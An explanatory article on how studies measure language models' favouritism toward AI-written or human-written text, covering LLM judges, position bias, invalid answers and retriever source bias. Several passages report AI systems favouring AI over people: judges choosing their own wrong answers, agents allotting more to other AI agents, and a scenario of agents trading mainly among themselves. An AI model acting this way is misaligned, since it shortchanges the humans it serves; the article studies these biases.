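# Biases in language models toward AI and toward humans: how they are measured and compared

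## What it means for a language model to favour AI or humans

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grade essays, screen job applications, review code and recommend products. Often they choose between something made by an AI and something made by a person, and they can favour either. Studies of this bias seem to conflict. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models choose products with AI-written descriptions more often than people do. But Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that models choose a literary passage less often when it is labelled as AI-written.

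Laurito and colleagues compared human and AI prose without revealing who wrote it, while Haverals and Martin kept the prose fixed and changed the stated author. A model can favour AI in one test and humans in the other without contradiction. For example, it may prefer AI prose when the source is hidden but rate a text lower when told that an AI wrote it.

### How a model comes to judge, advise and act

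A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by training the model on huge amounts of text. The model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. Most models that consumers use have also been fine-tuned, which means trained further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people like.

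A *judge* is a language model that someone asks, through a prompt (the text given to the model), to rate, compare or choose between items. Some papers call it an evaluator or selector. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave each model a question and two unsigned answers, told it to act as an impartial judge, and let it reply that one answer was better or that the two were about equal. Laurito and colleagues let the model recommend a product in free text, then sent that reply back in a second query to extract the number of the chosen item. The *generator* is the model that wrote the text being judged, and it can be the same model as the judge.

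Testing a model's advice takes little setup. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to follow or what company to start. Testing an *agent* takes more setup, because a surrounding program has to turn the model's output into an action and feed the result into the next prompt. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, built 64 agents and had them divide points between two recipients by picking one column from a table of payoffs.

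In all these roles, the model outputs a verdict, a list or a column number, and "favour" and "bias" describe patterns in those outputs. Using these words does not presuppose that a model has loyalties, a self, or any notion of being on the AI side. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) make the same reservation in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, describing their results as preferences embedded in generated text.

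A pattern that looks like group loyalty can come from a model's training text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", compared with 68% higher in human-written web text like that used for training. Fine-tuning on partisan Twitter posts widened the gap, but not when the team first removed the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from those posts. The experiment did not compare attitudes toward AI and humans, but it is a good reason not to infer a motive from a model's bias toward either.

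The same question came up about the product descriptions. Yu (2025) objected in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that "identity" is ambiguous for language models, and that the choices might reflect surface features of style. The original team's *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepted this as an alternative description but denied that it changes much. Treating an advert's style as evidence about the product is still a mistake, and the human seller loses the sale either way.

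### Six things a model can favour

The studies differ most in what they put in front of the model. Six objects of favour cover nearly all of them.

| What the model can favour | A leaning toward AI | The human-favouring counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an AI style | A shopping assistant picks the kettle with the chatbot-written advert over an equally good kettle with the seller's own advert | It picks the kettle with the seller's own advert |
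| Text labelled as AI-written | An essay grader raises a mark after reading a note that a chatbot wrote the essay | The same note costs the essay marks |
| The judge's own model's text | A model ranks its own answer to a health question above an equally good answer from a doctor | It ranks the doctor's answer above its own |
| An algorithm as adviser | A hospital assistant follows a risk score over a cardiologist with a better record | It follows the cardiologist although the score has the better record |
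| AI as a field | A careers assistant overstates salaries in AI more than salaries elsewhere | It understates them by comparison |
| AI systems as recipients | An agent gives more computing time to another software agent than to an employee with the same need | It gives more to the employee |

One prompt can trigger several of these biases at once. Suppose a start-up that sells AI software sends a pitch to an investor whose assistant is a language model. A chatbot drafted the pitch, and a line at the bottom discloses this. The chatbot's style and the start-up's line of business may help the pitch, while the disclosure may hurt it. If the assistant and the chatbot run on the same model, that may have a further effect. An investor who looks only at how often such pitches succeed cannot tell these effects apart.

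A preference for AI-style text is especially easy to confuse with a judge's preference for its own model's text, since that text is also AI output. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed data from Laurito and colleagues, in which the same five models generated and judged the text. He found that the models shared a preference for AI text, and he detected no additional preference for their own. A judge that favours its own model's text over another AI's is not showing a bias against humans.

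A claim about who wrote a text can also affect its score when real authorship does not. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was credited to another source. After excluding two judges that barely distinguished good answers from bad, the analysis found no such advantage for text the judges had actually written.

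Psychologists first studied the preference for algorithmic or human advisers in people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one, especially after seeing the algorithm err, because they lose confidence in it faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. *Algorithm aversion* means trusting an algorithm less than a human when performance does not justify the difference. The opposite tendency is *algorithm appreciation*, a term Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used in their paper's title. Bo and colleagues extended the question to language models.

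When a study measures bias toward AI as a field, the word "human" describes the alternative only loosely. The alternative to a degree in AI is a degree in another subject, and Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI with some closely related fields, such as cybersecurity and database administration. In such comparisons, "toward humans" is shorthand for "toward the options that are not AI".

Asking whether a model favours AI or humans as recipients is different from asking whose advice it thinks is more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues studied recipients by having their agents divide points. *Utility Engineering* (2025) infers from a model's choices how much of one good it trades for another, and reports that GPT-4o values the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. "Values" here refers to the position of a curve that the researchers fitted to those choices.

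### When a preference counts as a bias

Trabelsi and colleagues found AI in about three quarters of the recommendation lists they collected, usually in first place. They call this prominence rather than bias, because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear in such a list. They reserve "bias" for estimates that they could check against official records of wages and degrees.

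*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) defines bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. Unequal treatment can be appropriate, as when a hospital gives more care to sicker patients. So anyone who alleges a bias should say which standard the system breaks and whether breaking it is bad. In one of the paper's examples, nurses trust a diagnostic machine more than a doctor given the same amount of evidence, which breaks the standard of equal trust for equal evidence. Nurses who ignore a good machine break the same standard in the opposite direction.

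The standard against which a leaning counts as bias is its *reference point*. The literature on AI and humans has four main candidates.

Kulveit and colleagues define AI–AI bias as the extent to which models' preference for AI-written text exceeds people's. If AI prose carried reliable signs of a better product, people should respond to them too, so the rate at which people choose it is a rough upper limit on how much of the models' preference quality can explain. For film summaries by GPT-3.5, models chose the AI version 56% of the time and people 57%, so the models preferred AI text but showed no AI–AI bias. Yu objects that models may reward effective communication, and that the human texts may have been less polished. Kulveit and colleagues reply that professionals write many product descriptions and nearly all abstracts, and that "effective" means little unless the audience is specified.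 This reply is fair for adverts, which exist to inform human buyers, but weaker for technical work, where a model might notice a real merit that a lay reader misses.

Other models can replace people as the judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that other models give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so the subtraction removes the effect of the answer's quality. It also removes any preference that all the models share.

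When answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics or code but not in poems or holiday plans, a researcher can check whether the answer a judge prefers is correct. Chen and colleagues call a judge's self-preference legitimate when it picks its own correct answer over a wrong one, and harmful when it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. Bo and colleagues controlled accuracy directly. They showed models the past predictions of a human and an algorithm, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and reversed the roles in half the trials. A judge that followed the record would back the human and the algorithm equally often.

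If two texts are equally good, a fair judge should choose each equally often. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) applies this test to 20 models and reports that eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three showed almost no bias either way. The result depends heavily on whoever rates the texts as equal, because any bias in that rating carries over into the result.

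Haverals and Martin compared how often judges chose the AI-written passage when the labels were correct and when they were swapped. The passages were the same in both conditions, so differences in quality cannot explain a change in the judges' choices. For the same reason, the comparison cannot detect a preference for AI prose itself.

Papers also differ in which direction they count as positive. Haverals and Martin report a label effect of +34.3 percentage points for their models, where positive means toward humans, and Bo and colleagues use positive numbers for greater trust in the human. Trabelsi and colleagues use positive numbers for a leaning toward AI. From here on, positive means toward AI and negative means toward humans, so +34.3 becomes −34.3. When a judge's own text is involved, positive means toward its own model. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages,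 so 70% and 60% are ten points apart.

An invented example shows how much the measured bias depends on the reference point. An internet provider has 100 customer questions, each with one answer from an employee and one from a chatbot. Exactly one answer in each pair is right. A language model that isn't told who wrote the answers picks the chatbot's 70 times. A panel of customers, given the same pairs, picks the chatbot's 60 times. Relative to the customers, the model's bias toward AI is 70 − 60 = +10 percentage points.

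The provider then tries 20 more pairs in which both answers are right and equally clear. The judge picks the chatbot's answer in ten of them, so the bias is zero. The provider also reruns the original 100 pairs with the authors' names attached. The judge picks the chatbot's answer 55 times with the true names and 75 times with the names swapped, so the label effect is 55 − 75 = −20.

Accuracy gives the most awkward result, because the judge's mistakes can lean toward humans by count but toward AI by rate. The provider's engineers find that the chatbot was right in 80 of the 100 pairs. The judge picked it only 70 times in the first run, which looks like a bias of −10. But suppose the judge wrongly picked the staff answer in 15 of the 80 pairs where the chatbot was right, and the chatbot's answer in 5 of the 20 where the staff were right. Then more of its mistakes favoured the staff, but it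 passed over 25% of their correct answers and only 19% of the chatbot's.

Chen and colleagues found a version of this in real data. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was right, when the model Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. By this measure it looked like a good judge. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely wrong on these problems.

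## Choosing between ratings and choices, and controlling for order

A model judge's apparent bias depends partly on whether the researcher asks for ratings or choices. The model can give two texts the same rating and still favor one when it has to choose, and its choice may depend on which text came first.

### Scoring one item

In the simplest format, the judge sees one item and gives it a score. Researchers call this *pointwise* judging, and call a direct comparison of two items *pairwise* judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave models an instruction and one response, and asked them to score from 1 to 7 how well the response followed the instruction. Scores can show that two essays are both bad, whereas a comparison only shows which is better. Scores also suit tests of author labels, because a researcher can submit the same essay in two separate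 prompts and name a different author in each.

But scores can miss small preferences, because models use few of the numbers available. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs.

Scores can also bunch near the top of the scale, which is called a *ceiling effect*. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, and the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A flattering label can raise a score of 9.4 by at most 0.6 points, while a damaging one can lower it by up to 8.4, so penalties are easier to detect than bonuses near the ceiling. Choices also have a ceiling. If a judge already picks the AI text in 95% of pairs, a label can raise that rate by at most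 five percentage points.

### Scoring two items side by side

A judge can also score two items in one reply. Bo and colleagues gave models a list of 27 tasks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each one. For writing a news article, for example, the expert was a journalist. Each task then has a gap between its two scores, and these gaps can be summarised in more than one way.

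Suppose a judge rates the algorithm one point higher on nine tasks and the human nine points higher on the tenth. The mean gap is (9 × 1 − 9) / 10 = 0, so the judge looks neutral, but the algorithm gets the higher rating on 90% of the tasks, which is its win rate. If a program assigns each task to whoever has the higher rating, the win rate predicts how often it will choose the algorithm. If the program uses the ratings to decide how much weight to give each adviser, the size of the gaps also matters.

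Bo and colleagues reran their questionnaire on six newer models in January 2026. The mean gap between ratings of the algorithm and the human differed significantly from zero only for GPT-5, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict.

Ties complicate the win rate further. If the judge in the example also gives equal ratings on ten more tasks, the algorithm wins 45% of all 20 tasks, 90% of those with a winner, or 70% if each tie counts as half a win. A study that reports a win rate should specify how it counted ties.

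### Forcing a choice

In a forced choice, the judge has to pick one of two items. Haverals and Martin asked both people and models which of two passages better matched a given literary style. Using one format for both makes the results easy to compare. Laurito and colleagues used nearly the same format for both, but their human judges could say they had no preference, while the prompts told the models to recommend one item.

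Asking a model to choose between two answers can reveal differences that scoring them separately misses. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers together and allowed ties, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. GPT-5's separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference ratings favoured one answer. When comparing the answers directly, it picked the favoured one in 78.5% of those pairs.

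Tripathi and colleagues found a drawback to this sensitivity. They gave four Llama and Qwen models pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style. Each model gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In another test, the team took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts. This reversed about 35% of the choices, compared with 9% of the preferences implied by scores.

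The scores may be stable partly because a scale too coarse to reflect small improvements also won't reflect small distractions. But coarseness can't fully explain the stability. When the team made a faulty answer more assertive, pairwise judges became much worse at picking the correct answer over it, while the scores stayed about as accurate.

Studies of AI and human prose often test the effect of style, so asking a model to choose between texts is more likely to reveal a bias than asking it to score each one. But the result may not carry over to other uses. A model could show a strong bias toward AI-written adverts when it has to pick one kettle as a shopping assistant, but much less bias when it marks essays one at a time.

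### Bets, divisions and open-ended lists

A bet is a forced choice with a stake. After showing a model the track records of an expert and an algorithm, Bo and colleagues gave it a hypothetical $100 to bet on one of them, and warned that it would lose the money if it didn't bet. This tests whether the model uses the track records, but not how confident it is, because the stake is fixed.

A 50–50 split of bets is also ambiguous, because a model would produce it either by following the records or by betting at random. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to count the correct bets separately for trials where the human was better and trials where the algorithm was better.

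Asking a model to divide resources shows the strength of its preference in a single answer. Wang and colleagues gave their agents a payoff table with 13 columns, where each column that gave more to one recipient gave less to the other. The middle columns favoured neither. A model that habitually picked low column numbers could appear to favour one side, and a model that habitually picked the middle could appear fair. To account for these habits, the team also ran trials in which both recipients belonged to the same group, and used those choices as a baseline.

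Open-ended recommendations show what a model mentions unprompted. Trabelsi and colleagues asked 20 questions in five wordings each and accepted replies from which they could extract five ranked items. They used a fixed list of AI terms to record whether AI appeared and how high it ranked. Rank is undefined when AI is absent, so it means little on its own. A model that mentions AI in only one list out of ten, but always ranks it first, has an average rank of 1. A list of explicit AI terms can also miss indirect cases, such as advice to buy shares in a chip maker.

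### How order affects the answer

*Position bias* means choosing an item because of its place in the prompt. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose the first item half the time. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film equally often. For scientific papers, Qwen2.5-72B chose the first only 40% of the time.

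The range is wider in individual runs. Żatuchin recounted the 27 runs for which the study's files record position and found first-choice rates from 11% to 92%. He counted an item as decided by position if the judge picked the same position in both orders, which meant picking a different text each time. Position decided 40% of items in the median run, with a range of 8% to 84% across runs. The first-choice rate was also unstable. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in two runs on the same day, it chose the first summary 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

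Some newer models show much less position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with reasoning switched off and measured how far each judge's rate of picking the first option was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed Qwen 3 8B's bias, because its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

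Position bias also depends on the task. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model leaned toward the second on a set of text summaries. Among 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict, it picked the second summary both times in 273 and the first both times in 27. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that, on one set of long texts, the model chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs. Researchers therefore have to measure position bias in their own test rather than rely on a figure for the same model from another paper.

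### Why showing both orders is not enough

Showing each pair in both orders stops position from helping one side overall, but it pulls the measured preference toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose 80% of a judge's answers follow position, and the other 20% favour AI text 90% of the time. The AI text comes first in half the prompts, so the answers that follow position favour it half the time. The observed share is

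0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 40% + 18% = 58%.

When this judge responds to content, its preference is 40 points above an even split, but the study records only eight. In general, if a share *p* of answers follows position and the rest favour AI text at a rate *c*, the observed share favouring AI text is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*c*. The distance of this share from 50% is the distance of *c* from 50% multiplied by 1 − *p*.

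This can distort comparisons between judges. A second judge with the same 90% preference that followed position in only 20% of its answers would score 82% and look far more biased toward AI than the judge at 58%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for position bias, and that some models' real preference for AI text may be stronger than they measured. Position bias could also partly explain why models and people came out almost level on GPT-3.5's film summaries.

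One remedy is to count only the pairs for which the judge picks the same text in both orders. Suppose the judge in the example sees 100 pairs. It picks the AI text in both orders for 18 pairs, the human text in both orders for two, and the same position in both orders for 80. The AI text then wins 18 of the 20 consistent pairs, or 90%. In the runs that Żatuchin reanalyzed, removing the pairs decided by position changed the share choosing AI text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 at most.

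However, this discards 80 of the 100 pairs, and they may not be random. Position probably matters most when a judge sees little difference between the texts. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on a set of everyday questions and 17% on a harder set, though two of the strongest judges changed fewer verdicts on the harder set. If the discarded pairs are mostly near-ties, the 90% preference for AI text applies only to pairs on which the judge had a clear preference, not to the whole set.

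A judge that answers at random will pick the same position in both orders half the time, so some apparent position effects may be noise. Yagubyan put each comparison to the judges 50 times and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The order varied at random between repeats, so some of these reversals may be position effects. On average, it took 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Repeating each order several times helps separate a consistent position bias from chance.

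Żatuchin recommends keeping all items, recording the position for every answer, and estimating the effect of position in a statistical model. The share of items decided by position is still worth reporting, since readers need it to interpret either the 58% or the 90%.

### Refusals and invalid answers

Models sometimes refuse to choose, or reply in a form the researcher's program can't read. In the betting test, 9.9% of replies named neither side even though the prompt required a bet. Bo and colleagues excluded these replies, nearly all of which came from GPT-4-turbo. Laurito and colleagues rewrote their prompts when more than about half the answers were invalid, but accepted rates up to roughly 30% and left the invalid answers out of their percentages.

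Leaving out invalid answers is harmless only if they would have split between AI and human text as the valid ones did. That looks doubtful in three runs by Żatuchin in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. The number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142, and the share of valid answers choosing AI text rose from 54% to 66% to 70%. Each run had about 500 answers, so the number of choices for the AI text barely changed (roughly 258, 268 and 251). The share rose because choices for the human text fell from about 220 to 107.

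A simple check is to recalculate the result with all the invalid answers assigned to one side, and then to the other. For the run with 142 invalid answers, the share choosing AI text could be from about 50% to 79%. For the run with 22, the range is 52% to 56%.

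## Testing preference for AI-written text when authorship is hidden

To find out whether a model favours AI-written text, a researcher can show it two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by an AI, without revealing which is which. Laurito and colleagues adapted this test from studies of hiring discrimination. In one such study, economists sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, which signalled the applicant's ethnicity. In the test for models, only the style of the prose signals whether a person or an AI wrote each description.

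### How the test works

The team collected descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Żatuchin found only 93 of the papers in the recorded runs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B then each wrote their own version of every text.

For products, GPT-4 first listed the features in each seller's description, so that the models would get the facts without the seller's wording. Each of the five models then wrote a description from this list and the product's title. For papers, each model wrote a new abstract from the full text minus the original abstract. Early versions were two to three times as long as the human ones, so the team added a word limit to the prompt, which made the lengths roughly equal.

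The film comparison was less well controlled because the models received only a title and a year and had to summarize the plot from memory. Two summaries of the same film could therefore differ in content as well as style.

The same five models then judged the texts. Each compared every AI text with its human counterpart, in both orders, which gave 25 pairings of writer and judge for each kind of text. The prompts imitated requests people might make of an assistant. A 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues gives the wording for two of them. In the product prompt, the model had to recommend a product to a client who wanted a decision even if the products were more or less identical. In the paper prompt, it had to choose which of two papers to include in a literature review with room for only one. In the film test, the model recommended a film to buy.

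For a human comparison, thirteen research assistants judged the texts without knowing who had written them, with six people judging each kind of text. The only AI-written texts they saw were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study doesn't show how people would have judged the other three models' writing.

### What people and models chose

The models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, and people chose them 36% of the time. The AI–AI bias is the models' rate minus the people's rate, or +53 percentage points.

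| AI-written text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models | AI–AI bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| GPT-4, paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| GPT-4, film summaries | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| GPT-3.5, paper abstracts | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| GPT-3.5, film summaries | 57% | 56% | −1 |

For products, people usually chose the seller's description, while models usually chose the AI's. For GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, both groups usually chose the AI version, but models did so more often. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, people chose the AI version more often than models did, but the difference was one percentage point, which is too small to count as a bias toward humans.

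The product result holds for all five models in Żatuchin's reconstruction. They chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so even the lowest rate was 41 points above the human rate. They chose GPT-3.5's descriptions between 55% and 76% of the time, at least 26 points above the corresponding human rate.

The judges may have preferred the AI descriptions because they were pushier. The team had noticed that these descriptions tended to overstate, so for the preprint it also tried a prompt that withheld the product's title and no longer asked for text that would attract buyers. With this prompt, seven of the preprint's eight judges chose GPT-4's text about as often as before, while Llama 3 70B's rate dropped from 89% to 79%. GPT-3.5's advantage shrank by four to ten percentage points with seven of the eight judges. Sales language may therefore explain part of the preference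 for GPT-3.5's text, but it explains little of the preference for GPT-4's.

### Why choosing by style could be a mistake

In the product test, the model had to say which product to choose, but both descriptions were of the same one. Laurito and colleagues argue that a model that consistently prefers the AI version must therefore be either treating the style as evidence that the product is better, which is an error of reasoning, or favouring AI-style text for its own sake, which isn't what the user asked for.

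They think a *halo effect* is sometimes the most plausible explanation. In a halo effect, a good impression of one feature spreads to unrelated ones, as when people assume that a well-dressed stranger is honest. Here, AI prose would raise a model's rating of whatever the prose describes.

The argument assumes that writing style is not reliable evidence about the product. The preprint notes that models might be "superhuman" shoppers that pick up real signs of quality people miss, but considers this unlikely. It calls the product result clear but the paper result inconclusive. An abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, so a judge can reasonably infer something about the paper from it, and people also liked GPT-4's abstracts. The published article, which added the films, treats the three experiments and the human test together as strong evidence of bias, but the preprint's conclusion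 about the abstracts seems better.

If two products are identical and the model picks between them by writing style, the human seller loses a sale but the buyer is no worse off. The buyer loses only if the model would pick a worse product because its description is better written. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the products in each pair were equally good.

### The gate tax and a market of agents

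Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could harm people on a large scale. In the more conservative scenario, companies and institutions use models to help sort through large numbers of pitches. This puts anyone who writes their own pitch at a disadvantage, and the price of a good AI writer becomes a "gate tax" on being considered. People who can't pay are shut out, which widens existing divides, and people who do pay are spending money to make up for the model's bias.

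The size of this tax depends on how much a cheap AI writer helps. The product results suggest that it helps, but less than a more expensive one, since models chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 66% of the time and GPT-4's 89% of the time.

In the more speculative scenario, AI agents do business for themselves, and only they or the companies that own them have access to the best models. Agents that favour each other's pitches would increasingly trade among themselves, even when a human's offer was just as good. Human losses could accumulate, since people who lose business also lose capital and contacts that would help them win it later.

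Competition may not prevent this. Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time, but Laurito and colleagues reply that discrimination can persist in more recent models, which include market friction or imperfect reasoning. Becker's argument also requires some unbiased competitors, and there may be few of them if most buyers use assistants with the same preference.

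These scenarios are extrapolations from single choices between two texts. Sellers and buyers in a real market could respond in ways the experiment leaves out, such as giving the assistant a list of specifications instead of an advert.

### Yu's objections and the reply

Yu suspected that the human texts were less polished, and Kulveit and colleagues replied that many were professional work. The film summaries are an exception, because volunteers write them for Wikipedia. The team still considered them a realistic alternative to AI text because many other sites reuse them.

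The human votes are stronger evidence against this objection for products than for abstracts. In the preprint's counts, people preferred the seller's product description 138 times and GPT-4's 59 times, with no preference in 17 cases. If the sellers' texts were less polished, human readers didn't seem to mind. For abstracts, people favoured GPT-4's version, as the models did.

Yu added that if the models are only rewarding effective communication, it is unclear whether to correct the judge or give more people access to AI writing help. The team replied that "effective" depends on the audience, and this also applies when the audience is another AI. In that case, the results mean that AI writers are better than people at persuading AI judges, which is the risk the study was designed to investigate. Wider access would reduce the harm to sellers, but the judge would still be choosing products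 for the wrong reason.

Yu's remaining objection, to the language of identity, also came up earlier. To help settle it, both sides wanted an analysis of which features of the prose explain the models' choices.

### How much depends on the human judges

The researchers call their human test preliminary. The small number of participants weakens it more than the number of judgments does, because one person's taste affects all of that person's answers. If six people each judged the same number of texts, replacing one who always picks the human text with one who always picks the AI text would raise the average preference for AI text by 100/6, or about 17 points. An error that large would reduce the gap for GPT-4's product descriptions from 53 points to 36 and eliminate the gap for its film summaries.

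The human results also depend on whether "no preference" answers are counted. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the preprint reports 114 choices for the AI text, 100 for the human text and 35 with no preference. It counts all 249 answers, so the AI text gets 114/249 = 46%. Leaving out the undecided answers gives 114/214 = 53%, which is more comparable to the models' percentages because those exclude answers that named neither text. If the published rate at which people chose the AI text, 49%, also includes undecided answers, a similar correction would remove more than half of the 11-point gap. For GPT-4's products, the same correction to the preprint's figures raises that rate only from 28% to 30%.

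The assistants also weren't real customers. They were recruited through an online job board, with an effort to include people of different backgrounds. A larger test could have shoppers judge the text about products and researchers judge the abstracts, since different readers may want different things from a text.

### Evidence from newer models

The five models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and a preference found in GPT-3.5 may not exist in its successors. The closest tests of newer models concern scientific papers.

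In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review at a machine-learning conference. They took 100 human-written papers and had an AI system write competing papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 acted as the reviewers. When it compared papers with the same keywords, the AI paper won 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. Human annotators did not share this preference. The team attributed the gap partly to the style of the AI papers and partly to the model's bias against papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness.

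This agrees with the product result, but it isolates the effect of prose less well because the competing papers contained different ideas. The AI system also predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and invented results may look tidier than real ones.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and peer reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to estimate where authors and reviewers had used AI. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The larger difference for AI-assisted papers looked like favouritism.

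AI-assisted reviewers' apparent preference for AI-assisted papers disappeared once the team accounted for the quality of the papers. These reviewers were more lenient toward all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. The reviewers were people using AI, so the result doesn't rule out a bias in models that judge alone, but it shows how a difference in quality can look like a preference for AI text.

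*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the stylistic analysis that Yu and the original team wanted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in a confident style and in a hedged one, with instructions to leave the science unchanged. Six models then scored each version separately, and all six favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. For 21% of papers, its scores would have led to acceptance of only the confident version.

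Comparing the rewrites with the original papers is more informative about AI text. All six models scored the hedged AI rewrites below the originals, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident ones significantly higher. AI rewriting therefore didn't always raise a paper's score, and the tone of the rewrite could lower it. The test is limited because the rewrites left more than half of the sentences unchanged, so they contained less AI prose than a description written from scratch.

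Laurito and colleagues left open whether models penalise human writing in general or only signs of particular groups of people. The experiment also provides some evidence on this, because Claude rewrote the papers in styles typical of native and non-native English writers. None of the six judges treated the two versions significantly differently. Both versions were grammatical and fit for publication, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how models judge text with mistakes or in dialect.

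The preference also varies with the kind of text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, especially when the wording of the two was less similar. But when Haverals and Martin hid the authorship of literary passages, models chose the AI version only about half the time. A large bias in product descriptions therefore doesn't predict how a model will judge fiction.

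### AI-written text in search results

Search engines can also favour AI-written text by ranking it higher. Older ones mostly match words in the query to words in the passage. A neural retriever instead converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks passages by how similar their lists are to the query's.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite a collection of scientific abstracts and a collection of Wikipedia passages. They mixed the rewrites with the originals and ran searches on the combined collections. Human annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection and considered the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases and equally well written in at least 86%.

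In searches of the scientific abstracts, the neural retriever ANCE ranked a relevant AI rewrite first 24.7% of the time and a relevant human original first 15.3% of the time. BM25, which matches words, showed the opposite pattern, with 21.0% for AI rewrites and 26.7% for human originals. The team named the neural retrievers' preference for AI text *source bias*. The bias was stronger in monoT5, one of the rerankers, which are programs that reorder the first set of results. On the same collection, it ranked a relevant AI rewrite first 39.7% of the time and a relevant original first 19.7% of the time.

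*Perplexity Trap* (2025) offered an early explanation, arguing that neural retrievers overrate passages with low *perplexity*, meaning those whose words a language model can easily predict. AI-written text usually has low perplexity.

Later work suggests that the bias comes from the retrievers' training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the retriever Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with relevant passages. Before this training, it ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 27.7% of searches and an AI rewrite first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Perplexity measured with the trained retrievers predicted relevance barely better than chance.

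*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on almost every dataset, while the others had mixed preferences. Lengthening the AI passages, which were often shorter than the human ones, did not reverse the preference.

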